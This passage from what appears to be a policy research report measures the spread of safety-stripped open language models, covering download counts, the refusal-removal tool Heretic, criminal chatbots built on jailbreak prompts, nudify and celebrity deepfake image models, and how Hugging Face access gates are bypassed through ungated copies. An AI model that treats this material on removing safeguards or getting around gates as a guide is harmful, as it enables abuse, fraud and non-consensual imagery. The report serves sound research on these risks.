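*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face's public counter treats every request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software. A company that rents a new cloud machine each morning may download the same model every time. Developers' automatic tests also download the same model repeatedly, often many times a day. Small models attract a disproportionate amount of this traffic.

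Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, show how to remove much of the noise in download counts. Several of them work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models had 97.6% of all downloads, so more than half of the models on the hub had almost no users. If the same is true of stripped models, the number of repositories is much higher than the number of models people use.

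A test server that fetches a stripped model 50 times a day for a year would add 18,250 downloads to the public counter and 365 to the count under Longpre and colleagues' method, though it is only one user. Someone who downloads the model once and uses it every evening for a year would add one to each count.

Longpre and colleagues apply a second filter to some of their results to reduce the remaining automatic traffic. It ignores downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. Old models can keep collecting downloads because their names are written into software. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, kept downloading a small model called OPT-125M for its own tests. This may also explain many of the 24 million downloads that Lin, Li and colleagues count for the three GPT-Neo models, which are old and small.

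The one-year limit would also exclude some real use of stripped models. MythoMax, an uncensored model from 2023, was still the one Lin, Li and colleagues found most often behind commercial websites in 2025.

After cleaning, the total was 2.2 billion downloads for all 851,000 models, although the paper also gives a figure of 1.7 billion. Lambert and Brand used the public counter, with some filtering of outliers in the earlier data, and counted 2.04 billion downloads for only about 1,500 prominent language models between November 2023 and March 2026. Repeat downloads explain only part of the difference, because Lambert and Brand's count ends seven months later and downloads were growing about sixfold a year. Still, the same cleaning could considerably reduce the raw totals for safety-stripped models.

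Sokhansanj used the hub's raw figures, as did Lin, Li and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues have published a weekly download history of models on the hub, which somebody could combine with a list of stripped models. The result would leave out any model that was no longer public when they collected the data.

### What the counters miss

One download can serve thousands of people. The erotic role-play service Muah.AI had over 14,000 active users, according to its page on the chat platform Discord. Lin, Li and colleagues traced two of its models, renamed "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", to uncensored Dolphin models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's counter might have recorded Muah.AI as a single downloader. One download can also serve several people when someone passes a copy to friends on a memory stick, or when cloud providers keep cached copies for their customers, as Lambert and Brand say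 they do.

People also download models from other hubs. Lin, Li and colleagues searched five smaller ones and found 3,826 of the 11,598 models they studied on at least one of them, mostly the Chinese hubs OpenCSG (2,473) and ModelScope (1,670). Sokhansanj plays down such sites, partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. That regulation seems to have gaps, since 1,670 of the models were found there, although some may be original releases that the classifier labelled uncensored.

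Counts based on Hugging Face leave out downloads from Ollama, a one-command installer with its own model library. There, the account huihui ai offers a stripped Llama 3.3 with 31,800 downloads and a stripped Gemma 4 with 26,900. These numbers are modest, but they cover the easiest way to run a stripped model at home.

Download counts overstate the number of users when people download a model repeatedly, and understate it when people share copies or use hosted services. Nobody has measured either effect for stripped models. Lambert and Brand compared the main families of open models and found that downloads agreed well with other measures of use, such as traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter. This is a good reason to trust download counts for relative popularity, but it is weaker evidence for stripped models, which have hardly appeared on such marketplaces.

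### What people want from stripped models

The models' descriptions are the broadest evidence of demand. Lin, Li and colleagues sorted the uncensored models by the functions their makers advertised, and a model could be counted under more than one function.

| Advertised function | Models | Share of the 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Erotic or other adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
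| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Sex is a far more common selling point than hacking. The researchers call all ten functions malicious, but much of the sexual content is fiction and role-play between an adult and a machine, which many people would not consider harmful. Some of it, however, is plainly harmful. Users of Muah.AI wrote role-play scenarios that implied the sexual abuse of children, and when the company began deleting these scenarios, some users found ways around its rules.

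Lin, Li and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and 8 adult storytelling; some offered more than one of these. Many also offered ordinary models, including GPT-4o. Twenty-five of the 52 sites used a model commercially when its licence did not allow it, so the licence terms evidently did not deter them.

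The researchers also found 229 public code projects that used uncensored models. Most were ordinary tools, such as voice assistants and document readers. The researchers classed only 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs found a much higher share, a quarter, among applications built around Venice's model and service. The two studies looked at different models and used different criteria, so neither percentage should be applied to stripped models in general.

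AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) is a better guide to what people actually ask for than descriptions and applications, which show what makers expect people to want. AI Forensics investigated popular image tools on Hugging Face and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It also found that 6.7% targeted a minor. This is direct evidence that harmful requests can account for much of a freely available tool's use. But people who want such pictures seek out image tools, so the percentages don't apply to stripped language models.

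### Criminal services and forums

Early criminal chatbots relied less on stripped models than their reputation suggests. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums from November 2022 to October 2023. They found 14 services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They labelled five of these services "uncensored LLM", but two of the five, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, used OpenAI's Davinci models through the company's API. A third, DarkGPT, also claimed to use Davinci. The clearest link to a downloadable stripped model was FreedomGPT, whose documentation led the researchers to an uncensored version of Llama 2.

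Other services used prompts to trick a commercial model into complying. Lin and colleagues collected 182 such prompts, which most often targeted OpenAI. The best-known service, WormGPT, advertised that it used GPT-J, which needed no stripping in its original release. Criminals in 2023 therefore had at least two alternatives to a stripped model.

The market was small and full of fraud. WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months, but when researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, none gave them access. Among the services that did work, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT produced malicious code that ran and escaped detection by the scanning service VirusTotal, and WolfGPT used one of OpenAI's models to write phishing emails that got past a spam filter.

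By 2025, uncensored models were more visible on these forums but still rare. Lin, Li and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found that 32 (0.2%) involved such models. Twenty promoted applications. In the others, experienced users recommended models and explained how to build a private alternative to the paid criminal chatbots. One shared a ready-made script for building a "DarkGPT".

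These guides may matter out of proportion to their number, because one skilled person's work saves effort for every reader. The researchers searched for models by name, so they would have missed sellers who hide which model they use, as Muah.AI did.

The evidence from 2026 is anecdotal. According to NPR, Alice saw a user of a cybercrime forum ask how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommend Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. These reports show that would-be offenders know about stripped models, but not how many use them or whether the person in the chat room was telling the truth.

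### How many users mean harm

Nobody knows what share of the people who run stripped models use them to hurt anyone. The available figures are for models and websites, not users. Four percent of models are advertised for offensive cybersecurity, which includes legitimate security testing, and 10 of 52 websites offer hacking help or malicious code. A forum listing shows what criminals discuss, but most users of stripped models may never visit such a forum.

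The number of dangerous users is very uncertain. Suppose the 43 million downloads in Sokhansanj's study came from a million people. If one in 1,000 of them does serious harm, there are 1,000 dangerous users, but if one in 100,000 does, there are 10. The published evidence does not rule out either rate, because developers can't see what people ask models that run on the users' own computers.

The AI-assisted plots and attacks recorded by Tech Against Terrorism involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but *Guardrails Under Test* does not say how many involved a stripped model. Its author, Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation, notes that arrests and prosecutions come months or years after the conduct, so the toll from tools that spread in 2026 would barely show yet.

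Hadley also responds to sceptics who argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that AI makes them more efficient without transforming what they do. He accepts most of this, but says a stripped model on a private computer is that kind of technology, and also appeals to terrorists because no company can monitor its use or cut off access. His argument is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt stripped models, but it is not evidence that many have.

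In his organisation's tests, ordinary models often helped as well. Their compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, giving research instead of an explicit wish to cause harm. The two stripped models complied much more often, but someone willing to lie and try again may not need a stripped model.

A helpful answer also does not show that the user could carry out an attack. About a third of the responses in Hadley's pilot gave more help than an ordinary web search would, but the pilot graded the responses and did not test what a reader could do with them. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested practical performance in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. The help made no significant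 difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

The trial shows that access to a capable model does not automatically give a beginner practical skill. But with 153 participants, it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, people can now download better models than the novices had. The result also has little bearing on harms that need no laboratory. A phishing email or a faked nude picture is finished when the model produces it, so access to a model is much closer to all that a user needs.

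## Before and after easier tools: what the time series show

People published about 89 new safety-stripped language models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the removal tool Heretic came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of applications that use stripped models also grew, but that growth began several months before Heretic existed. Both series come from 10a Labs, and they are the nearest thing so far to a natural experiment on convenience tooling for AI models.

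### What 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific makers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates. It rejected 30% as false hits and accepted 12,360: 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets.

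No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so its error rate is unknown. A steady error rate would have little effect on a before-and-after comparison. If GPT-5 wrongly accepted a tenth of the originals in both periods, both monthly figures would be too high, but the ratio between them would still be right.

Errors that changed over time are a bigger concern. Many makers tag their models with the tool's name, and Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". A keyword search finds these more easily than a fine-tuned model from 2024 with a vague description. The search also missed any model that disappeared before it began, and older models had more time to disappear. Both problems exaggerate the rise, but they can't plausibly explain all of it. That would require the search to have missed nearly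 three-quarters of the earlier originals.

10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications and narrowed 44,705 candidates down to 1,643 projects that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37% of these, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. 10a Labs judged 411 projects (25%) explicitly malicious and called the rest ambiguous. It counted a project as malicious if its makers designed it for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the absence of safeguards, which can include some erotic fiction. Most of the projects have attracted little attention. Together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), an average of seven per project.

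### How much of the rise was due to Heretic

Before Heretic, anyone making a safety-stripped model had to understand how a language model represents refusal internally, or know how to fine-tune one. Heretic reduced the work to a single command. 10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, when they made up 55.5% of new originals. That implies about 238 originals in November, well over twice the earlier average.

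In early 2026, Heretic's share was 54%. If that share applies to the whole period after its release, people used Heretic to make about 183 of the 338 monthly originals and other methods to make about 155. The 155 is 75% higher than the old average of 89, so something besides Heretic was probably rising. How much Heretic added depends on how many originals people would have made without it.

| Assumption | Originals a month without Heretic | Added by Heretic |
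|---|---|---|
| Output would have stayed at its earlier average | 89 | 249 |
| Other methods would have produced 155 anyway, and no Heretic model would have existed | 155 | 183 |
| Other methods would have produced 155 anyway, and makers would have produced a third of the Heretic models by other means | 216 | 122 |

The first row is 338 minus 89, so it includes growth in other methods in Heretic's effect. The other two rows imply that output was 2.2 or 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been. That range seems fairer than the raw ratio of 3.8.

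An average over 22 months also doesn't show any growth during that period. If output had climbed steadily from 30 originals a month in January 2024 to 148 in October 2025, the average would be 89, and the same trend would have produced about 164 a month after Heretic's release. On that assumption, ordinary growth would explain all the output from other methods, and Heretic would have roughly doubled the total.

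Other methods are an imperfect control group, however. They produced about 106 originals in November and then roughly 170 a month, so much of their growth may have followed Heretic's release. Publicity about Heretic could have attracted people who ended up using something else. Some of the models counted under other methods may also be unlabelled Heretic models. Over the whole study period, 21% of originals had no information about how the maker removed the refusals, and another 17% were recognisably abliterated but did not name a tool. If those shares held after November and makers used Heretic for every such model, other methods would have shrunk to only about 27 originals a month because makers were switching to Heretic.

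Interest seems to have been growing beyond Heretic, judging by the number of accounts publishing stripped models. 10a Labs credits Heretic with raising that number from roughly 640 to 1,055. These are running totals, which can only rise, so the rate of new accounts is a more useful measure. It rose from about 29 a month before Heretic to 92 a month after it. But Heretic users averaged 4.6 models each, so the roughly 820 Heretic models imply only about 180 users, some of whom had published stripped models before. More than half of the 415 newcomers must therefore have used another method or left no record of using Heretic.

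Heretic does seem to have increased how much each maker publishes. About 49% of its users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning, even though Heretic users had less time to publish a second. One account used Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days. This fits the theory that automatic removal matters most for less popular models. It also means the number of models can rise much faster than the number of people who want them.

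At 183 a month, there would have been about 1,300 original Heretic models by late May 2026. Weidmann's figure of 3,500 therefore probably includes repackaged copies, unless production accelerated again.

### Other explanations for the jump

New base models are the most obvious alternative explanation, since each release gives makers something new to strip. The share of new stripped repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, with most of those models coming from Alibaba's Qwen family. But that share then stayed between 43% and 51%, so the switch to Chinese models had finished before Heretic arrived. A popular new release in late 2025 could still have contributed.

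General growth in open-weight AI explains only a little of the increase in stripped models. Hugging Face had more than 2 million models in September 2025 and, according to AI Forensics, over 2.9 million in July 2026. That is an increase of around 45% in ten months, while the monthly output of stripped models nearly quadrupled. Demand for stripped models may have grown faster than Hugging Face as a whole, perhaps because people had become more annoyed by refusals. AI coding assistants could also have helped people write their own removal scripts, which would make them convenience tools too, though nobody built them for this purpose.

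Interest and the use of coding assistants usually grow gradually, so they explain a sudden jump in November less well than Heretic does. A stronger test would compare base models that Heretic's first version could process with similar ones it could not. If only the compatible models gained extra stripped versions, growing interest would be an unlikely explanation. Knowing which week makers published each original would also help, because Heretic could not have caused a rise that began before its release.

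Withdrawing Heretic would be a poor test of whether removing an easy tool reduces the output of safety-stripped models. The GitHub user Vinay-Umrethe already hosts a version under the same name, and anyone who has downloaded the program can keep using it. If Heretic's author deleted the original and output did not fall, that would show only that copies had replaced it.

### Ollama and the growth in applications

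Developers published about 30 new applications based on stripped models a month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before Heretic was released, so Heretic can't have started it. 10a Labs links it to Ollama and its model library. 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their documentation, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

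The choice of models supports the same conclusion. Dolphin models are used in 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama's library, which lets a developer add Dolphin to a project with one command. The account huihui-ai published 192 original stripped models, but only 109 applications use any of its models. Those applications are more prominent than most, with an average of 39 stars each, so an application count understates huihui-ai's importance.

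Much of the malicious software also depends on other people's models. One GitHub user offers a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both based on an older Dolphin model. 10a Labs describes such programs as conventional applications whose malicious behaviour comes from their instructions, their connections to other tools and their interface. People who work this way don't need to strip a model themselves, so an easier removal tool would save them no work.

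Still, this is weaker evidence about Ollama than the November jump is about Heretic. Ollama was already available in 2024, so its launch doesn't divide the period into a before and an after. 10a Labs refers to the "maturation" of Ollama's library but doesn't measure it. The 43% figure shows how developers obtain models, but many of them might have used another installer if Ollama had not existed. Coding assistants also improved in 2025 and made small applications of every kind quicker to write.

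A comparison with unmodified models would help to separate these causes. If applications using unmodified models through Ollama also increased fivefold between mid-2024 and late 2025, then Ollama, coding assistants or general enthusiasm helped all open models, and stripped models only kept their share. If the increase was much smaller for unmodified models, demand for stripped models was probably growing faster than demand for unmodified ones.

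Researchers could also check when each stripped model entered Ollama's library. If new applications for a model increased soon after it was listed, and similar models outside the library showed no change, this would be good evidence that Ollama caused the increase. The evidence would be stronger if the listing dates depended on something unrelated to popularity, such as a backlog, because otherwise Ollama might be adding models that were about to become popular anyway.

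Repackaging is a less likely cause of the change in mid-2025. The busiest repackager had been active since January 2024, so developers could get compressed copies throughout the period. Other people repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, but huihui-ai's originals account for about 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, while the average for everyone else's is below two. Repackagers evidently put most of their effort into models from makers with a following. Their work is probably necessary for wide use, but it can't explain a sudden rise if it was available all along.

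The number of applications probably depends more on how easy models are to run than on how easy they are to make, because the friction of making a model occurs once, while the friction of running it affects every user. The timing supports this too, but it does not show that Heretic had no effect on applications. Someone has to repackage a new model, and developers have to notice it before they build anything, so four and a half months may be too short to see the result. At least one Heretic model has already reached a commercial service. Venice.ai sells access to a version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash with "Heretic" in its name.

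Neither series counts users. The best-supported result, that Heretic raised the output of new stripped models, concerns the first of the five meanings of spread, and the Ollama result concerns the third.

### Image models of real people

The record for image models is longer. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", 34,439 in all. These were uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and had been downloaded 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each. They differ from stripped language models because their makers mostly add the ability to depict a particular person and do not need to remove a refusal. They are still a useful comparison because cheap fine-tuning made them much easier to produce.

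In a closer study of more than 2,000 such models from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Makers tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models on Civitai "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some makers hid the intended use to comply with the site's rules. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so the study can't show how many of the models produce convincing or explicit pictures. Not all the subjects were famous. One woman depicted by a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

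Four in five of the celebrity models were LoRA adapters. Some makers said in their model descriptions that they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person, and an online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Hawkins and colleagues report these figures but did not time the process themselves. They call the equipment consumer-grade, although graphics cards with that much memory are expensive and most home computers don't have one.

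Hawkins and colleagues think efficient fine-tuning was the main cause of the rise, and cite the large share of LoRA adapters as evidence. That share shows which method makers preferred, but not how many models they would have made without LoRA. It also dates from 2021, before Civitai opened, so it can't by itself explain why uploads jumped in August 2024.

That month, the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a new open-weight image generator. Flux made better pictures and was also cheaper to customise, so the effects of quality and ease are hard to separate. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people, and makers were uploading almost 2,400 new celebrity models a month. The Heretic comparison calls for similar caution, because a new base model can produce a sudden jump in derivatives even when the tools for making them are not new.

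Users tipped a total of about $1,500 for all the celebrity models, or roughly four cents per model. Half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one model, while a single account uploaded 975. With so little money involved, many of the occasional uploaders might have given up if training had taken a day instead of 15 minutes, though the prolific ones were presumably more determined.

One-click trainers could lower the barrier further. The user uploads pictures to a website and the company's computers do the training, so the user doesn't need an expensive graphics card or have to know the software. Hawkins and colleagues did not separate models made this way from those trained at home, and there appears to be no published estimate of how much such trainers have added. A researcher could make one by combining Civitai's upload dates with the trainers' launch dates and a record of which trainer each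 maker used. The data would have to come from before Civitai banned models of real people, because the ban would hide later growth.

### Demos, websites and paid access

A person who wants a fake nude picture no longer has to download or train anything. Hugging Face offers free demonstrations, called "Spaces", that run in a browser. In July 2026 there were 1.5 million of them, covering every kind of AI. AI Forensics took the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the result before showing it to the user, and none checked the request.

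AI Forensics then identified nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and asked each one to undress an AI-generated woman. Seven complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. AI Forensics tested the models as it found them, without tricks to get round safeguards, so the convenience for these users was in running a permissive model, regardless of who had made it permissive.

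AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. AI Forensics found that 73% of requests were sexual, which it considers a minimum because it did not advertise the Spaces for sexual use.

The error message could also have pushed the figure in the other direction. Someone determined to get a nude picture might reword the request several times, while someone who only wanted to remove a background might go elsewhere. AI Forensics deleted duplicates but deliberately collected no account information, so it can't say how many people made the requests. A few persistent users could have made many of them.

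The targets were very different from those on Civitai. Recognisable people made up only 3.6% of requests, and AI Forensics says the vast majority concerned ordinary people, although some of the input pictures may have been AI-generated. This may be partly because a celebrity model takes some effort to make but many strangers can then use it, while an editing tool needs only one photograph, which makes it practical to target a classmate or colleague in whom nobody else is interested. If so, easier tools have changed who is at risk as well as how many pictures people make. A comparison between two websites at different dates can't establish this, but the number of celebrity models is clearly a poor measure of the danger to everyone else.

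AI Forensics has no earlier measurement to compare with its own. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives a trend for dedicated undressing websites. Ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One well-known site had 1.98 million visits that month, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

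That site gained about a million monthly visits, while the ten together gained only about 400,000. If it was one of the ten, and if its traffic six months earlier was close to its average, the other nine must have lost visits overall. This looks like substitution. Data from that site alone would have shown traffic doubling, even though the market was barely growing. Use of a removal tool could likewise grow quickly because people switched from older methods, while total use barely grew.

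Advertising may have kept the traffic up. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 undressing tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September. Other tools are harder to count because they are disguised. *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports on an investigation that found explicit image generators in hundreds of apps that looked like pet photo editors, language tutors and other harmless products.

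A new law may provide a better before-and-after test. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was planned to start on 2 December 2026. Researchers could compare traffic from the European Union with traffic from elsewhere, provided they allow for users who disguise their location.

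Access to hosted stripped language models is cheap too. 10a Labs lists Venice.ai's uncensored text model at $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) and its uncensored role-play model at $0.50. Answers are charged separately, but a casual user would still pay very little. 10a Labs also found 110 projects that refer to Telegram, where a user only has to message a bot.

The startup Abliteration, which already sold access to a stripped GLM-5.3, added a cheaper model on 23 October. The new model is a stripped version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and can also read images, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026). The company says the product is for defenders who need a model that can do cyber work. It launched in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about seven in ten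 websites. Wright notes that others might be interested too, and mentions an earlier TechCrunch test in which Abliteration's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen.

Abliteration also advertises that it does not retain customers' prompts or the model's answers, but it can still count its customers and total their payments. Comparing those figures from before and after 23 October would show whether a lower price attracted new users or mainly saved existing ones money.

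## Gated downloads and licence click-throughs: what they have held back

The monthly counts of new stripped models jumped with the release of Heretic, but no gate has produced an equally visible drop. There appears to be no published record of a model's downloads before and after its developer added or removed a gate, so the evidence comes from comparing gated families of models with ungated ones, from the copies that circulate outside the gates, and from one famous leak. None of it shows that gates have held back many stripped models. The best evidence that light access terms deter anybody comes from genetics, where they deterred scientists.

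### How a gate works

A new model page on Hugging Face has no gate unless the developer turns on access requests. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes what happens once they are on.

1. The user logs in and opens the model's page in a browser, which is the only place to make a request.
2. The user agrees to share a username and email address with the developer. The developer can also ask for a company name, a country or an intended use, and can add a box to tick promising not to use the model commercially.
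3. Under automatic approval, the files become available at once. Under manual approval, the request waits until the developer accepts or rejects it. A rejected user can't ask again.
4. The user downloads the files in the browser, or with a program that carries the user's access token. The program can repeat the download any number of times without a new request.
5. The developer can download a list of everyone who asked, with their names, email addresses, the time of each request and its outcome.

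Users can type anything into the form. A developer who wants stricter screening can run it elsewhere, as Meta did on its own website when it first released Llama 2. The developer can also withdraw access at any time, but this only stops further downloads.

The gate applies only to one page. If an approved user uploads the same files to a new page, that page starts without a gate, and people who download from it give no details to the original developer. This is often legal. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, lets people redistribute the model as long as they include a copy of the licence and display "Built with Meta Llama 3".

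Companies can also make their own gates lighter. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a paid feature in which one approved request gives a user access to every model in a collection, including models the company adds later. Someone approved for an old model then doesn't need to request access to its successor in the same collection.

Meta has asked more of people downloading its models than Google has. Google's *Access Gemma on Hugging Face* asks users to log in and accept a licence, and says that "Requests are processed immediately." Google kept this licence click-through for Gemma 3. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page also requires contact information, and Meta's developer guide, *Hugging Face*, says that reviewing it can take a few days.

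Some applicants fail that review. In the thread *My request to access Meta-Llama-3.1-8B model is rejected*, started by aiml34, two students explain that they need the model for a course. The undergraduate who wrote *Request for Reconsideration of Access to Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct* was studying how humanoid robots move, and needed Llama only because another program depended on it. Public complaints are a skewed sample, since a fraudster has little reason to complain on a forum. But they do show that the review turns away harmless people, as the theory of ordeals predicts when a burden does not fall mainly on those who mean harm.

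### How many downloads pass through a gate

Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to record whether each of 2,875 popular models was gated. These models account for about half of all downloads on Hugging Face. Through 2022, gated models had essentially no downloads. In 2025, they had 3.6% of downloads, with 2.4% for models whose users only had to accept conditions and 1.2% for models whose users also had to provide information.

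The paper describes gating as increasing. The increase is clearer for the stricter kind, whose share in 2025 was 1.7 times its earlier level. The lighter kind's share fell from 3.3% in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025 but stayed above its pre-2025 average.

The total looks small partly because it covers every kind of model, including many that classify pictures or help with searches. Models that generate text accounted for 20.3% of downloads in 2025. If all the gated downloads were of text generators, about 18% of text-generator downloads would have been gated. The real share is lower because some gated models make images.

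None of these percentages measures how many people the gates stopped, because they count only those who got through. The share could be 3.6% whether half of the visitors to a gated page gave up or almost none did. The missing number is how many people opened a gated page and never sent a request, which Hugging Face may well have.

### Llama and Qwen

The closest available comparison is between Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, the two model families that people most often strip of their safeguards. Meta has gated Llama downloads in some form since the first version in 2023, while Alibaba lets people download Qwen without a gate.

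Llama is gated but is not under-represented among stripped models, which suggests that gates do not reduce stripping much. In the repository count by 10a Labs, 57% of stripped models came from Western originals, and Llama supplied 52% of those whose original 10a Labs could identify, or roughly 30% of the total. Chinese originals supplied 38%, and Qwen made up 80% of those. Qwen's share was therefore also about 30%, even though it had about twice as many downloads as Llama, according to Lambert and Brand.

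| | Llama (gated) | Qwen (ungated) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stripped repositories, to March 2026 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Approximate number of those repositories | 3,600 | 3,700 |
| Downloads of the family, to March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million |
| Stripped repositories per million downloads | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Derivatives of every kind, mid-2026 | About 32,000 | 151,448 |

The last row comes from a Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, which says Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama. On these figures, stripped models make up about 11% of Llama's derivatives and between 2% and 3% of Qwen's. The dates of the figures differ by several months, but that is too little to explain the gap.

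Download totals vary with the counting method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads of Qwen2.5 in 2025 and more than 500 million of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, a ratio of only about 1.5. On these figures, Llama still has more stripped repositories per download than Qwen.

Age could explain some of this, since Llama was the standard choice for fine-tuning in 2024 and its stripped versions had longer to accumulate. But a comparison of recent months gives a similar result. Chinese models were the basis of 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count, while their share of new stripped repositories had stayed at about half since mid-2025. Western models were therefore still over-represented among the stripped ones. This comparison is looser, because some popular Western models have no gate and Lambert and Brand leave out repackaged copies, which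 10a Labs counts.

The figures don't establish what effect Meta's gate had, mainly because the gate can affect the download count as well as the amount of stripping. It may push people from Meta's own pages to ungated copies, and Lambert and Brand's total for Llama would miss those downloads. If Llama's true downloads were twice the recorded number, the two families would have about the same rate of stripping. Demand for stripping may also differ between the families, because people have more reason to strip models that refuse more requests.

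A few makers' preferences also affect how often each model family is stripped. Ten accounts published 45% of the stripped repositories that 10a Labs found. One of the most prolific makers, huihui-ai, chose Chinese originals 61% of the time, while another, MuXodious, chose Western ones 83% of the time. If either had different preferences, the families' shares would shift even if the gates stayed the same.

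A simple explanation for the number of stripped Llama repositories is that the gate is a one-time friction, and the few hundred people who publish most stripped models can fill in a form. The gate could still have had a real effect that other differences between Llama and Qwen hide. If it prevented half of all stripped Llama repositories, there would have been about 7,200 without it, or nearly four times as many per download as for Qwen. This is possible but more complicated, because something else must then have made Llama extraordinarily attractive to strip.

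Google has since created a better test by changing the licence for its Gemma models. Earlier versions, which supply about a tenth of stripped repositories, have a click-through and custom terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new version would use Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, so that developers would not have to deal with "prescriptive terms". Users would therefore have little to agree to in a click-through.

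Heretic came out between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, so simply counting stripped versions of each would not isolate the effect of Gemma 3's gate and terms. Qwen models can serve as a comparison, because Alibaba released Qwen3 a month after Gemma 3, and Qwen3.5 shortly before Gemma 4. If the number of stripped versions made within three months of release rose much more from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 than from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, the gate and terms had probably been holding some back. Similar rises would suggest that they had little effect. The data from 10a Labs end just too early for this comparison.

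### Copies outside the gate

People can usually find an ungated copy of a gated model. Mozilla's *Gemma 3 12B Instruct* page offers Google's gated model and the software to run it in a single file, with a command that downloads it directly. Users on Hugging Face's forum recommend looking for such copies. In *Unable to access Llama3.1 model despite having access granted*, one user tells people who can't provide their personal information that they will have to find another copy. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, another explains that Meta's employees decide on requests by hand, and adds that other copies can be found by searching.

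Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. That is several times the share of all gated models combined, though most of the repackaged models were probably never gated.

Their ranking for the same year also allows a rare comparison between a gated original and an ungated copy. A version of Llama 3.2 1B repackaged for use in web browsers and on phones was among the ten most-downloaded models, with 1.0% of downloads. Meta's gated original was not in the top ten, so it had at most 0.8%.

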